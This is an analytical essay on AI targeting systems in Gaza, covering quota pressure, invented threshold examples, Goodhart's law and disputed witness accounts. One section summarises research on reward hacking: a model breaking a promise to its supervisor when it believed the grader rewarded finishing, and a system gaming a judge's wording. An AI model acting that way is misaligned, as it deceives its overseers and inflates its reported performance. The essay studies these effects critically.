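Some other evidence supports this. Trew's airmen, who served in the air force rather than the new unit, had described rewards for new targets almost four years earlier. A former intelligence officer told +972 that the emphasis with Habsora was "on quantity and not on quality". Kochavi's public remarks also matter, because officers who hear the head of the army boast of 100 targets a day can infer that he wants high numbers. Sylvia lists pressure to create or approve many targets among the likely reasons for hurried reviews, but he was commenting on the magazine's reporting, so his view is not independent confirmation.

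However, Kochavi also gave the share of new targets that the army attacked, which is at least a rough check on whether commanders found them useful. In its replies to +972, the army discussed international law, warnings to civilians and Hamas's use of civilian buildings, but not how it assessed its analysts. It later told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". That could be true of each analyst's work on a typical file even if the unit was under pressure to produce more files.

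A belief about what superiors reward can change behaviour without any written rule. The SEALs' intelligence staff in Anbar had no quota and still felt pressure to produce targets. But one person's belief cannot show how strong the effect was. Measuring it would require the unit's evaluation forms and promotion records, or a comparison of how many candidates its analysts rejected in busy and quiet weeks.

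### The dispute among the commanders

Some Israeli intelligence officers had worried about the quality of the work for years before October 2023. Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them anonymously, and found what the Post called a fierce debate at the top of the military. Critics questioned whether the software's findings were accurate, whether anyone examined them closely enough, and whether reliance on AI had weakened Israel's other intelligence work.

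One internal audit found that some Arabic-processing programs misinterpreted important slang. Another found that a language program's predictions were less accurate than a human officer's would have been. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish this use from the literal one. These audits covered language tools that supplied information to the targeting process. They did not measure how many of Habsora's recommendations were valid, and a check against a second source might catch a mistake like the one about *batikh*.

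The critics also thought senior officers were giving the predictions too much weight. An analyst could open a file and see the information behind a prediction, but the reports sent to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said. A commander reading these reports could not know when to ask for a second opinion, or notice if one kind of source was wrong more often than the other.

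Under Sariel and other leaders, Unit 8200 cut Arabic specialists, broke up some groups that did not work on data mining, and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. By October 2023, 60 per cent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. Former commanders met to discuss what they saw as a "religious attitude toward AI" and complained that the unit had lost its "culture of warning", in which junior analysts could take their concerns straight to top commanders. Two of them considered this loss a significant reason Israel was surprised on 7 October. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans to break through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

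These critics spoke after the worst intelligence failure in Israel's recent history, when everyone involved had reason to blame someone else, and some may have lost influence in the reorganisation. Their account of 7 October is also mainly about warnings that did not reach commanders, which does not show that the intelligence service was bad at locating tunnels.

Misztal, whom the intelligence division had briefed on its AI in 2021, defended the investment. He said the army had stressed its rigorous checks on recommendations, and that the faster Israel could find and destroy an enemy's capabilities, the shorter and less deadly a war would be. Mimran partly agreed: he thought Western armies had to adopt such tools, but called them a game-changer for pace and not for quality.

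Sariel declined to comment to the Post. He had announced in September 2024 that he would leave the army, and Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'* reports that he cited his responsibility for the failures before the attack. Since then, Unit 8200 has reportedly recruited more Arabic-speaking analysts, some of them to evaluate and criticise its AI systems.

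## What a quota does to a ranking system

Outsiders cannot check what happens to Habsora's recommendations when commanders ask for more of them, but an invented example can show how a list gets worse as it gets longer. The numbers in the example do not describe any real system or city.

### One hundred thousand buildings

Suppose a city has 100,000 buildings and 3,000 of them are valid targets, such as weapons stores and command posts. An automated generator gives each building a score. The scores of the 97,000 ordinary buildings follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. The valid targets' scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread but an average of 2. Staff set a threshold, and every building that scores above it goes on the target list.

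| Threshold | Buildings on the list | Valid | Not valid | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 607 | 476 | 131 | 78% |
| 2.5 | 1,528 | 926 | 602 | 61% |
| 2 | 3,707 | 1,500 | 2,207 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 8,554 | 2,074 | 6,480 | 24% |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 roughly triples the number of valid targets on the list but multiplies the number of wrong buildings by 17. The staff lowered it because a commander asked for 3,700 targets, and they could supply that many only by accepting lower scores. Nobody changed the software or padded the list. Precision falls this fast because ordinary buildings outnumber valid targets by 32 to 1, so the 2.3 per cent of them that score above 2 amount to 2,207 buildings.

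### The last target on the list

Precision is an average over the whole list. A commander deciding whether to extend the list from 1,528 buildings to 3,707 needs to know how many of the 2,179 added buildings are valid. Only 574 are, or 26 per cent. Precision for the longer list is 40 per cent because it includes the higher-ranked buildings, which are more often valid.

The marginal target, the very last one on the list, is worse still. For a building with score *s*, the odds of being valid are the ratio of valid to ordinary buildings in the city, multiplied by the ratio of the heights of the two bell curves at that score:

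*odds* = (3,000 ÷ 97,000) × exp(2*s* − 2)

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. A score of 3 gives odds of 1.69 to 1, a 63 per cent chance of being valid, and a score of 2 gives odds of 0.23 to 1, or 19 per cent. So 40 per cent of the entries on a list can be valid even when the last one has less than a one in five chance of being valid. Dell and Querubin's estimates for South Vietnam also applied only to marginal targets.

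The same decline happens over time if a daily quota stays fixed and no new intelligence arrives. Suppose the air force strikes the 607 highest-scoring buildings on the first day and the next 607 on each day after that. On the first day, 78 per cent of the buildings are valid targets. By the sixth day, staff have reached scores just above 2, and only about one building in five is valid. In a real war new intelligence arrives, so the decline may be less steep.

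### A better system and a bigger quota

Suppose engineers improve the software so that valid targets score 3 on average instead of 2, while ordinary buildings still average 0. A threshold of 2.2 then gives a list of about 3,700 buildings, as before, but precision rises from 40 to 64 per cent, and the number of wrong buildings falls from 2,207 to about 1,350. This is a strong argument for automation, as long as the quota stays the same.

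Commanders may instead take the better software as a reason to ask for more targets. If they ask for about 9,300, the staff have to lower the threshold to 1.5, and precision falls to 30 per cent, which is worse than the old software achieved with the old quota. The improved list can grow by about 80 per cent, to about 6,650 buildings, before its precision falls back to 40 per cent. But the number of mistakes matters more than the percentage to the people inside those buildings, and the list can grow by only 28 per cent, to about 4,730, before it includes as many wrong buildings as the old list did.

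Even perfect software could not fill a quota of 9,300 with valid targets, because the city has only 3,000. At most about 32 per cent of a list that long could be valid. General Clark's goal of 2,000 targets in Yugoslavia would have had the same problem if General Short was right that there were at most 300 solid ones. At least 85 per cent of a full list would then have been weaker targets, however carefully the planners chose.

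Automation also lets an army search more places, which can lower precision even if the threshold stays fixed. Suppose the original software, with its threshold still at 3, scans another 900,000 buildings in districts that contain no valid targets. It adds about 1,215 wrong buildings to the list of 607, and precision drops from 78 to 26 per cent.

### Minutes per building

So far every building above the threshold has stayed on the list. In practice people review the candidates, and a good review can remove many mistakes. Ten analysts working eight hours each have 4,800 minutes in total. If they must finish the list in a day, they have about 8 minutes per building for a list of 607, but only 1.3 minutes for a list of 3,707.

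To estimate the effect of hurrying, this example also assumes, with invented figures, that an 8-minute review catches 80 per cent of the wrong buildings and a 1.3-minute review catches 20 per cent. Both also reject 5 per cent of the valid targets by mistake. After review, the short list has 452 valid targets and 26 wrong buildings, a precision of 95 per cent. The long list has 1,425 valid targets and 1,766 wrong buildings, a precision of 45 per cent. Review raises precision by 16 percentage points on the short list and by only 4 on the long one. The long list is therefore less precise both because its candidates were worse and because reviewers checked them less thoroughly.

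More analysts would solve much of this. With 61 of them, every building on the long list could be checked for 8 minutes, and precision would be about 76 per cent. An army that uses software to move analysts from searching to checking could therefore have a longer list that is still fairly accurate.

Reviewers may also be too willing to agree with the machine. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military software, reports a common objection that decision-support systems worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer suggests, and action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing. Both would lead a hurried analyst to approve a target. But Wood and colleagues also warn that criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. For example, a program that transcribes intercepted calls can fail in different ways from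 one that nominates buildings as targets.

A valid target may contribute almost nothing to the campaign objective. If one valid target in five matters to the campaign, and the score does not predict which ones, then before any review the list of 607 contains about 95 targets that matter (16 per cent) and the list of 3,707 contains 300 (8 per cent).

### When a higher score means a worse target

In the example, a candidate with a higher score is always more likely to be valid, so a commander who wants quality only has to raise the threshold. Whether this works in general depends on the kind of errors the software makes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) takes a measure *M* that equals the true goal *G* plus an error, and examines what happens to *G* as selection narrows to the candidates with the highest *M*. It calls Goodhart's law "weak"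 when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and "strong" when it is harmful.

The outcome depends mainly on how often very large errors occur. If goal and error are both normally distributed, huge errors are so rare that the measure remains useful even under very strict selection. The correlation between *M* and *G* among the top candidates shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors follow an exponential distribution and the goal has an upper limit, stricter selection helps up to a point and then has no further effect. If the errors follow a power law, under which huge errors are much more common, stricter selection first improves the goal and then worsens it, until the chosen candidates are no better than a random draw.

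For errors of this last kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. When measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than the top 49 per cent of candidates can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14 per cent. The score in the invented example has a correlation of only about 0.32 with validity, but its errors are normally distributed, so the top 0.6 per cent still makes the best list in the table. A high correlation in a test is therefore weak evidence that a system's most confident recommendations are good.

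A small change to the example makes strict selection harmful. Suppose 200 of the ordinary buildings are bakeries whose night-time lorries make them resemble weapons stores in the software's data, so their scores average 4.

| Threshold | Valid targets | Bakeries | Other wrong buildings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 195 | 2,202 | 38% |
| 3 | 476 | 168 | 131 | 61% |
| 4 | 68 | 100 | 3 | 40% |
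| 5 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 11% |

Precision is highest with a threshold near 3. Above that, raising the threshold removes valid targets faster than it removes bakeries. A commander who asked for only the system's highest-scoring recommendations would get 36 buildings, 32 of them bakeries.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that the harm can be unlimited in their model if the largest errors occur among the worst candidates. The equivalent in targeting would be software whose largest errors are about the buildings where a strike would do the most damage, such as a crowded shelter full of telephones.

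They also worry about algorithms that change the world they measure. In a small simulation of a content recommender, they compared 100,000 settings using a measure that underestimated how addicted the user would become. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the setting it ranked highest scored 986 on that goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. They do not regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems. But strikes do change a city, because people flee, crowd into other buildings and take their phones with them. A score built on last month's patterns may be badly wrong about where they have gone.

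These results don't establish which kind of error a real targeting system makes. Most of the theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal, and no army has published the distribution of its system's errors. An army could find out whether its system is wrong more often at the top of its list by checking the top separately from the rest.

### Experiments on language models

Developers of language models often train a second program, a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then choose or train for the answers it scores highly. In the best-known experiment on this problem, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers optimize too heavily for these scores. Because human judgements were expensive, they used one large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller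 reward models on its preferences. They then used the smaller models to pick the best of up to 60,000 answers, or to train the language model, and checked the results against the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores went on rising. When they picked the best of *n* answers, the gold score *R* followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from what the model would normally write, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at *d* = *α* ÷ 2*β*. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were little better than chance.

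Gao and colleagues also worked out that ordinary noise could not explain the fall. If quality and error are independent and normal, expected quality always rises with the measured score, as in the example without the bakeries. They attributed most of the decline to the extremal Goodhart effect. For instance, a reward model might learn from typical answers that longer is better, and keep giving longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where length helps.

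Later work found that the decline is not inevitable. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare picking the top-scoring answer to winning an auction, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. They prove that, for a broad class of selection methods, true quality can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. They recommend that selection stop at the turning point. Finding that point requires examples whose true quality is known. In the city with the bakeries, this would mean researching enough buildings at each score to find that a threshold near 3 is best.

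Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of labelled data. They found that it grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of labelled comparisons and *K* measures how hard one selects. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted closely. Because of the logarithm and the square root, this 500-fold increase in data raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. Selecting harder than the data can support gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Armies probably have few targets whose true nature somebody later confirmed on the ground, and more computing power would not make up for that.

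These results apply only partly to targeting, because a quota usually makes selection less strict. Gao and colleagues ran into trouble by being too selective, taking the single best of thousands of answers, whereas a staff with a high quota accepts weak candidates from the bottom of the list. The experiments are therefore most relevant when an army scans an ever larger area for a fixed number of targets, or picks out only the highest scores for quick approval. The experiments also had a gold model that could score every answer immediately, but after an air strike it may take weeks to find out what a building was, if anyone ever does.

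### Learning what approvers accept

Few armies have good records of whether past strikes helped the campaign, so engineers may train a generator on past approvals instead. In the example, the hurried analysts approved 3,191 buildings, 1,766 of them wrongly. If engineers train the next version on those approvals, more than half of its examples of valid targets will be mistakes. The new version may then agree with the analysts more often, which looks like an improvement.

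Training can also strengthen features that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a toy model in which the reward depends only on the quality of an action. A trait that tended to accompany quality became more common during training, and one that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer. If well-researched target files also tend to be long, a program that drafts files and learns from approvals could begin to write longer ones even when it has no more to report.

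*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar commercial case. A system had to find defects and explain its reasoning, and another program judged the explanations. After a change to the system's instructions, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent because they used wording that the judging program tended to pass. The system's precision at finding defects did not improve. The SEALs in Anbar had likewise filled their raid plans with stock phrases.

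More capable systems may go further and act on what they believe the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single training run, before any safety training. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

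The researchers trained two copies each of the early and late versions of the model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish the job. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

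So the late version's honesty depended much more on what it predicted would be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found none that accounted for the change. The trend was weaker and less certain in two of their four main coding tests, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tried.

This experiment does not apply to a program that only scores buildings, since such a program has no beliefs about a grader. It could matter for language-model agents that gather evidence and write target files, if developers trained them by rewarding each approval. Such an agent might learn to write whatever the validation board accepts. Højmark and colleagues did not test this scenario or any army's software, but their result is a reason to test such agents before using them.

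### Testing the remedies

Random audits are the simplest remedy to try on the example. If auditors drew 100 buildings at random from the list of 3,707 and spent half an hour on each, they would probably estimate the list's precision at between 30 and 50 per cent. That estimate is accurate enough to distinguish the list from the short list, with its precision of 78 per cent, but not to detect a decline of a few points. The audit would also take 50 of the ten analysts' 80 hours a day, so it could not be done daily without extra staff.

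Auditors would learn more if they sampled each range of scores separately. They would find that only about 26 per cent of the buildings scoring between 2 and 2.5 were valid, and that there was a problem at the very top of the list in the city with the bakeries. They would also need a different kind of evidence from the software's, because an auditor who looked at the same lorries would approve the same bakeries. Wahi similarly argues for preserving evidence of quality that is independent of the score. Auditors should also check some rejected buildings and keep records of them, which the Israeli army lacked in 2021.

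A cap based on review time would shorten the list directly, whereas an audit only measures the problem. If the army decides that each building needs 8 minutes, ten analysts can review about 600 a day. Compared with the hurried review of 3,707 buildings, the cap gives up 973 valid targets and avoids 1,740 mistakes. A commander who needs the missing targets can get many of them by hiring more analysts at the army's expense. But the limit of 600 a day can become a quota. By the sixth day, staff would be filling it mostly with invalid targets, so the cap also needs a minimum score.

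A cap also cannot remove a systematic error. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies language-model systems that filter out answers that seem unsafe, then pick the highest-scoring answer left. If 1 per cent of candidates are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, the system picks an unsafe answer 63 per cent of the time from 100 candidates and 99 per cent of the time from 500. The paper shows that limiting how strongly a system favours high scores keeps the problem from growing without bound, but does not remove unsafe answers that have already passed the filter. A no-strike list followed by a ranking has the same structure. If a clinic is missing from the no-strike list and has a high score, a shorter target list may still include it.

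Giving analysts credit for rejecting weak candidates changes their incentives more directly. Suppose an analyst earns *a* points for each correct approval and *r* points for each correct rejection, and thinks a building has probability *p* of being valid. Approving it earns *pa* points on average, and rejecting it earns (1 − *p*)*r*, so the analyst does best to approve only if

*p* > *r* ÷ (*a* + *r*)

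If correct rejections earn nothing, the analyst maximizes reward by approving everything. If correct approvals and correct rejections earn the same, the analyst does best by approving only buildings that are more likely than not to be valid. In the original example, this has the same effect as raising the threshold to a score of about 2.74, which gives a list of roughly 990 buildings, of which 70 per cent are valid.

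Rewarding analysts for rejecting targets fails if the army counts every rejection. The city has 97,000 ordinary buildings, and an analyst could collect points by opening files on obvious houses and closing them again. The army should therefore give credit only for decisions on candidates that the software has put forward, and only when an audit confirms the decision. Auditors do not need to check every case, because analysts who do not know which files will be checked have the same reason to judge each one honestly. But pressure from a superior who still asks every evening for 3,700 targets could easily outweigh the points.

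None of these remedies addresses valid targets that contribute nothing to the campaign. For that, staff could also score each target's contribution to the objective. It is safer to set a minimum probability that a target is valid, and rank only the targets that meet it by contribution, than to rank every target by probability multiplied by contribution. Multiplying would put a building with a 20 per cent chance of being a headquarters, worth 10 points, above a building with an 80 per cent chance of being a minor weapons store, worth 1 point, even though the first building is probably not a valid target.

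The contribution score is an estimate, and it often comes from people who want the strike. The targets with the highest scores will tend to be those whose importance somebody has overestimated, by the auction argument of Khalaf and colleagues. The score also has to change as strikes destroy other targets in the same system. Assessors would have to compare the predicted effects with the real ones after the strikes, which takes more time with every target on the list.

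## Pressure for targets and counts of the dead in Gaza, 2023–2025

An Israeli intelligence officer, speaking anonymously, has said that after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the army lowered its threshold for selecting targets in Gaza because a commander wanted a longer list. The army denies much of what he and his colleagues described.

During the war the army published running totals of the targets it had struck and the militants it had killed. Its January 2024 data release had thirteen categories, including humanitarian aid, but Breaking Defense found that the July release gave only those two totals. According to FDD's Long War Journal (2025), the army's spokesman said in April 2025 that the operation then under way aimed to dismantle Hamas's government and military wing and to press the group to return the Israeli hostages. The two totals measure output, and a rise in either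 would not necessarily bring those goals closer.

### Strikes per day

By 10 November 2023, the 35th day of the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza. This rate was much higher than in its earlier operations there, and higher than later in the same war.

| Period | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
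| 2014, first 17 days | 17 | about 3,400 | 200 |
| 2014, whole war | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 5 days | 5 | 2,687 | 537 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |
| April 2025 | 10 | about 600 | 60 |

Israel struck roughly twice as many targets a day in 2023 as in the first 17 days of the 2014 war, based on the 2014 figure that Israel National News reported at the time. The 2023 rate was about four times the average for the whole 2014 war, but that comparison is less fair because Israel struck far fewer targets a day in that war's later weeks.

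The totals are inexact. Breaking Defense (2024) noted that the army does not define "target", so one target may have taken several bombs. In the first five days the army dropped 6,000 bombs on 2,687 targets, an average of just over two each. Strike totals also differ from nomination totals. According to Ynetnews' *Over 31,000 bombs, and 186,000 flight hours*, about 7,000 attacks were "flash" attacks, which ground troops requested on the spot, so those targets probably never went through the target bank.

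Even the contribution of the target centre, the unit that used Habsora, is uncertain. *32,000 Air Targets Struck* (2024), the Israel Defense Forces' summary of the war's first six months, lists about 32,000 targets struck from the air in Gaza. It also lists just over 3,600 targets that the centre had marked as potential threats since the war began. That is about 20 a day, a fifth of the rate that Kochavi claimed for 2021, and equal to 11 per cent of the number struck. The category may leave out many of the centre's nominations. If it does not, most of the targets struck came from the pre-war target bank, troops in the field, or other staffs.

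The high rate did not quickly cripple Hamas. +972 Magazine quotes the Israeli commentator Avi Issacharoff, who wrote on the 14th day of fighting that the group's military arm did not appear to have suffered significant harm.

### From the cabinet to the targeting room

The demand for more targets reportedly started with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) repeats the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth*’s account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu then said he did not care about targets and told him to bring down buildings.

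If the account is accurate, Netanyahu wanted destruction and used the figure of 5,000 only to convey how much. Army procedure still called for a target before each planned strike, so lower-ranking officers would have experienced this as a demand for targets.

Most of the evidence for what such a demand might have looked like in a targeting room comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), another investigation with Local Call. In earlier wars, its sources said, the army marked only senior militants for attack in their homes. An officer had to confirm each man's rank, find his address and phone number, and establish when he was at home. This was possible for a few dozen people. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, including the junior members, whom it had not routinely tracked.

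The Lavender software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Sariel's book on human-machine teams suggests clues that such a system could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets. At its peak, the list had about 37,000 names.

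About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that Lavender had identified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then reportedly let officers adopt the software's results without examining the evidence behind them. An officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, to make sure the person was a man. Tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a targeted man entered his family's home, and the army could then bomb the house if the expected civilian deaths were within the limit in force.

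B. said that on a day without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said his superiors kept demanding more targets: "They really shouted at us." Another officer said he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect, he thought this was a serious decision that senior officers should perhaps have been making.

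The 90 per cent figure is weak evidence of accuracy among those additional targets, because it applied to the list that staff had sampled and a lower threshold would have added weaker candidates, as in the invented city. Even if the figure had held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 would have been wrong. Staff also checked only whether a person belonged to Hamas. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home.

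The definition of "Hamas operative" also changed. B. said that at times the army defined it so broadly that the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A lower threshold and a broader definition both make the list longer, but a targeting room might lower the threshold to add targets on a slow day, whereas the definition reflects a decision about whom the army is fighting.

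### What the witnesses could know

The magazine interviewed six intelligence officers, all of whom had served in the war and used AI to produce targets. Four gave the figure of 37,000, three described unguided bombs being used on junior militants, and two reported the limits on civilian deaths. The evidence of quota pressure is thinner. The shouting, the lower threshold and the 20 seconds all come from B., and the 1,200 additions come from the officer who made them.

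B. was a senior officer in a target operations room, so he could know how long he spent on a name and what his superiors demanded of him. He did not say who shouted, what number they wanted, or how far and how often the threshold fell, and he could not have seen how every other room worked. The officer who added the 1,200 people could explain his own reasoning, and it is revealing that he needed no order. But he added them to a tracking system and did not say how many of them the army later bombed.

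The witnesses also disagree in places. B. recalled that "we finished [killing] our targets very quickly", while an officer called C. said the targets never ended and there were always "another 36,000 waiting". Both could be right if B. was describing the period before the list grew so long, or if most people on it were not at home on a given night. The dates are harder to reconcile. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, after which the army stopped to save bombs. Yet the army supposedly approved the general use of Lavender only about two weeks into the war, and another source said the army began to track everyone on the list a few weeks after that. If E.'s account was true of the whole army, Lavender's list had much less effect than the magazine suggests.

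Not all the witnesses wanted to condemn the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and a colleague argued that verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. In *+972 and Local Call*, a GIJN article for investigative journalists, Yuval Abraham, who wrote the report, describes two types of source, whistleblowers and people who talk openly because they think everything in the war was justified. Sources of the second type have little reason to invent the worst features of a practice they defend.

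Abraham and Rachel Szor later made the documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for expected civilian deaths. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. They had already published some of the testimony in the magazine's reports, so the film is not fully independent confirmation of those reports.

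### The army's reply

The IDF published its response in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. It says it is completely false that Habsora and Lavender select targets autonomously (IDF, 2024). By its account, a trained analyst always identifies the target, and an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from that attack. The IDF says that Habsora suggests physical objects for the analyst to investigate, and that Lavender is a database that cross-references intelligence about people in armed groups and is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

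Some of this is compatible with the officers' account, since a database could rate people as likely militants without being a list of *confirmed* ones. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an officer who headed Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. He may not have meant Lavender, but the army plainly had software that worked this way.

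The army maintains that a commander approved every strike, which could be true even if the commander relied on an analyst who had checked only that the target was male. B. himself said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of the expected civilian deaths.

The army and the officers contradict each other about the rules. The army says its regulations require an analyst to examine independently the basis of each suggestion. The officers said the army waived this requirement for junior militants and told them to treat Lavender's output as an order. If hurried analysts ignored the regulations, the army's description of its rules could still be accurate. But if a formal order waived the examination, the description is wrong for at least part of the war. The army referred to the regulations "in force", which it updates as needed, but did not specify which version applied in October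 2023. The text of the order approving Lavender would settle this, and so would the system's logs, which presumably recorded when analysts opened and approved each file. The army also did not say whether anyone had lowered a threshold or demanded a number of targets.

The accounts also conflict over civilian deaths. The officers reported fixed limits of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, while the army says it assesses each strike individually. The IDF told the *New York Times* that it never approved an attack aimed only at a single Hamas commander when it expected to endanger more than 100 people. B. said that in a strike on a battalion commander in December 2023 "we knew that we would kill over 100 civilians". Both statements could be true, because the IDF's denial covers only attacks aimed at a single commander, and the army says that some senior figures were with other militants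 in important military sites. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, which defends the army, accepts that early in the war the army gave tactical commanders wider authority to approve strikes.

Zlochin (2026) objects in the *Jewish Chronicle* article *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* that intelligence officers see only the first part of the process. Strike planners, commanders and lawyers come later, and they may change the weapon or the timing or cancel the attack. This is a good reason not to treat an officer's initial estimate of civilian deaths as the final decision, but it is a weaker objection to B.'s account of his own review and of the demands on him. The *Guardian*, which produced the film, replied that its witnesses included people involved in operations and final authorisation. One of the officers in the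 Lavender report also said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes, although the army says that officers who identify targets do not decide to strike them.

Ynetnews' *IDF* reports, citing defence sources, that later stages of review rejected hundreds of proposed targets because of expected civilian deaths or the possible presence of hostages. The rejection rate cannot be calculated without the total number of proposals. A few hundred rejections out of 1,000 would suggest a strict review, but out of 30,000 they would be about 1 or 2 per cent.

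### Orders, quotas or software

Several of the officers blamed what the army permitted. An officer called D. said that once every target connected to Hamas was legitimate and almost any civilian harm acceptable, thousands of people were bound to die. In January 2026, Andy Milburn, a retired colonel, similarly blamed permissive targeting, broad definitions of a threat and an emphasis on protecting Israeli troops. In *Analysis on the rocks*, a rebuttal for the Henry Jackson Society, Fox argues that Milburn overlooked facts on the ground.

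The timing of the strikes supports the policy explanation. The army struck 537 targets a day in the first five days and about 410 a day over the next thirty, so the fastest bombing came before the reported approval of Lavender, though Habsora was already in use. On 9 October the army's spokesman said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". Of the 2,687 targets in those five days, the army classed 1,329 as "power targets", a category that included high-rises, banks and government offices. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army hit such buildings to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. One said that staff in earlier operations had to look for high-rises in which half a floor had some link to Hamas. Finding such buildings does not require a program like Lavender, which rates 2.3 million people.

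Deaths per strike also rose. By 11 November 2023, at least 312 families had lost ten or more members, according to UN data, compared with 20 in the whole 2014 war. There was one such family for every 48 targets in 2023, and one for every 263 to 312 targets in 2014. Such losses became about six times as frequent per target, whereas the ratio would have stayed about the same if Israel had only struck more targets of the same kind in the same way. The comparison is rough because artillery killed some of these people and displaced relatives had crowded into the same houses. A report on ReliefWeb, a UN information service, found an average of 10.1 deaths for each air strike that caused casualties in October 2023. This was well above the average in earlier operations in Gaza, although individual strikes in Mosul and Aleppo had been deadlier.

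A lower threshold puts more of the wrong men on the list, but it does not increase the number of relatives killed when a man's house is bombed. Permission to accept more civilian deaths can increase that number, as can using a cheaper, unguided bomb that brings down the whole building. The increase in deaths per strike therefore points more towards policy than towards quota pressure, unless the pressure also shifted strikes from military sites to homes.

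*Patterns of harm analysis*, by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, documents at least 65 incidents in October 2023 that each killed 20 or more civilians. Twenty is the highest reported limit on civilian deaths for a strike on a junior militant. The targets may have been more senior people or military sites, or the army may have underestimated how many people were present.

The software mattered more for the junior militants. The army could not have examined tens of thousands of people with the method it had used for a few dozen, so the decision to target all of them would have had much less effect without automation. Ben Daniel argues from this that AI provided the means to carry out what politicians intended. But software did not set the pace of strikes for the rest of the war. By April 2025 the army was striking about 60 targets a day, a seventh of the earlier rate. The sources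 in the Lavender report said that the army had stopped producing junior targets in bulk partly because of American pressure. It had also become harder to connect people to addresses, because most homes had been destroyed and most of the population displaced.

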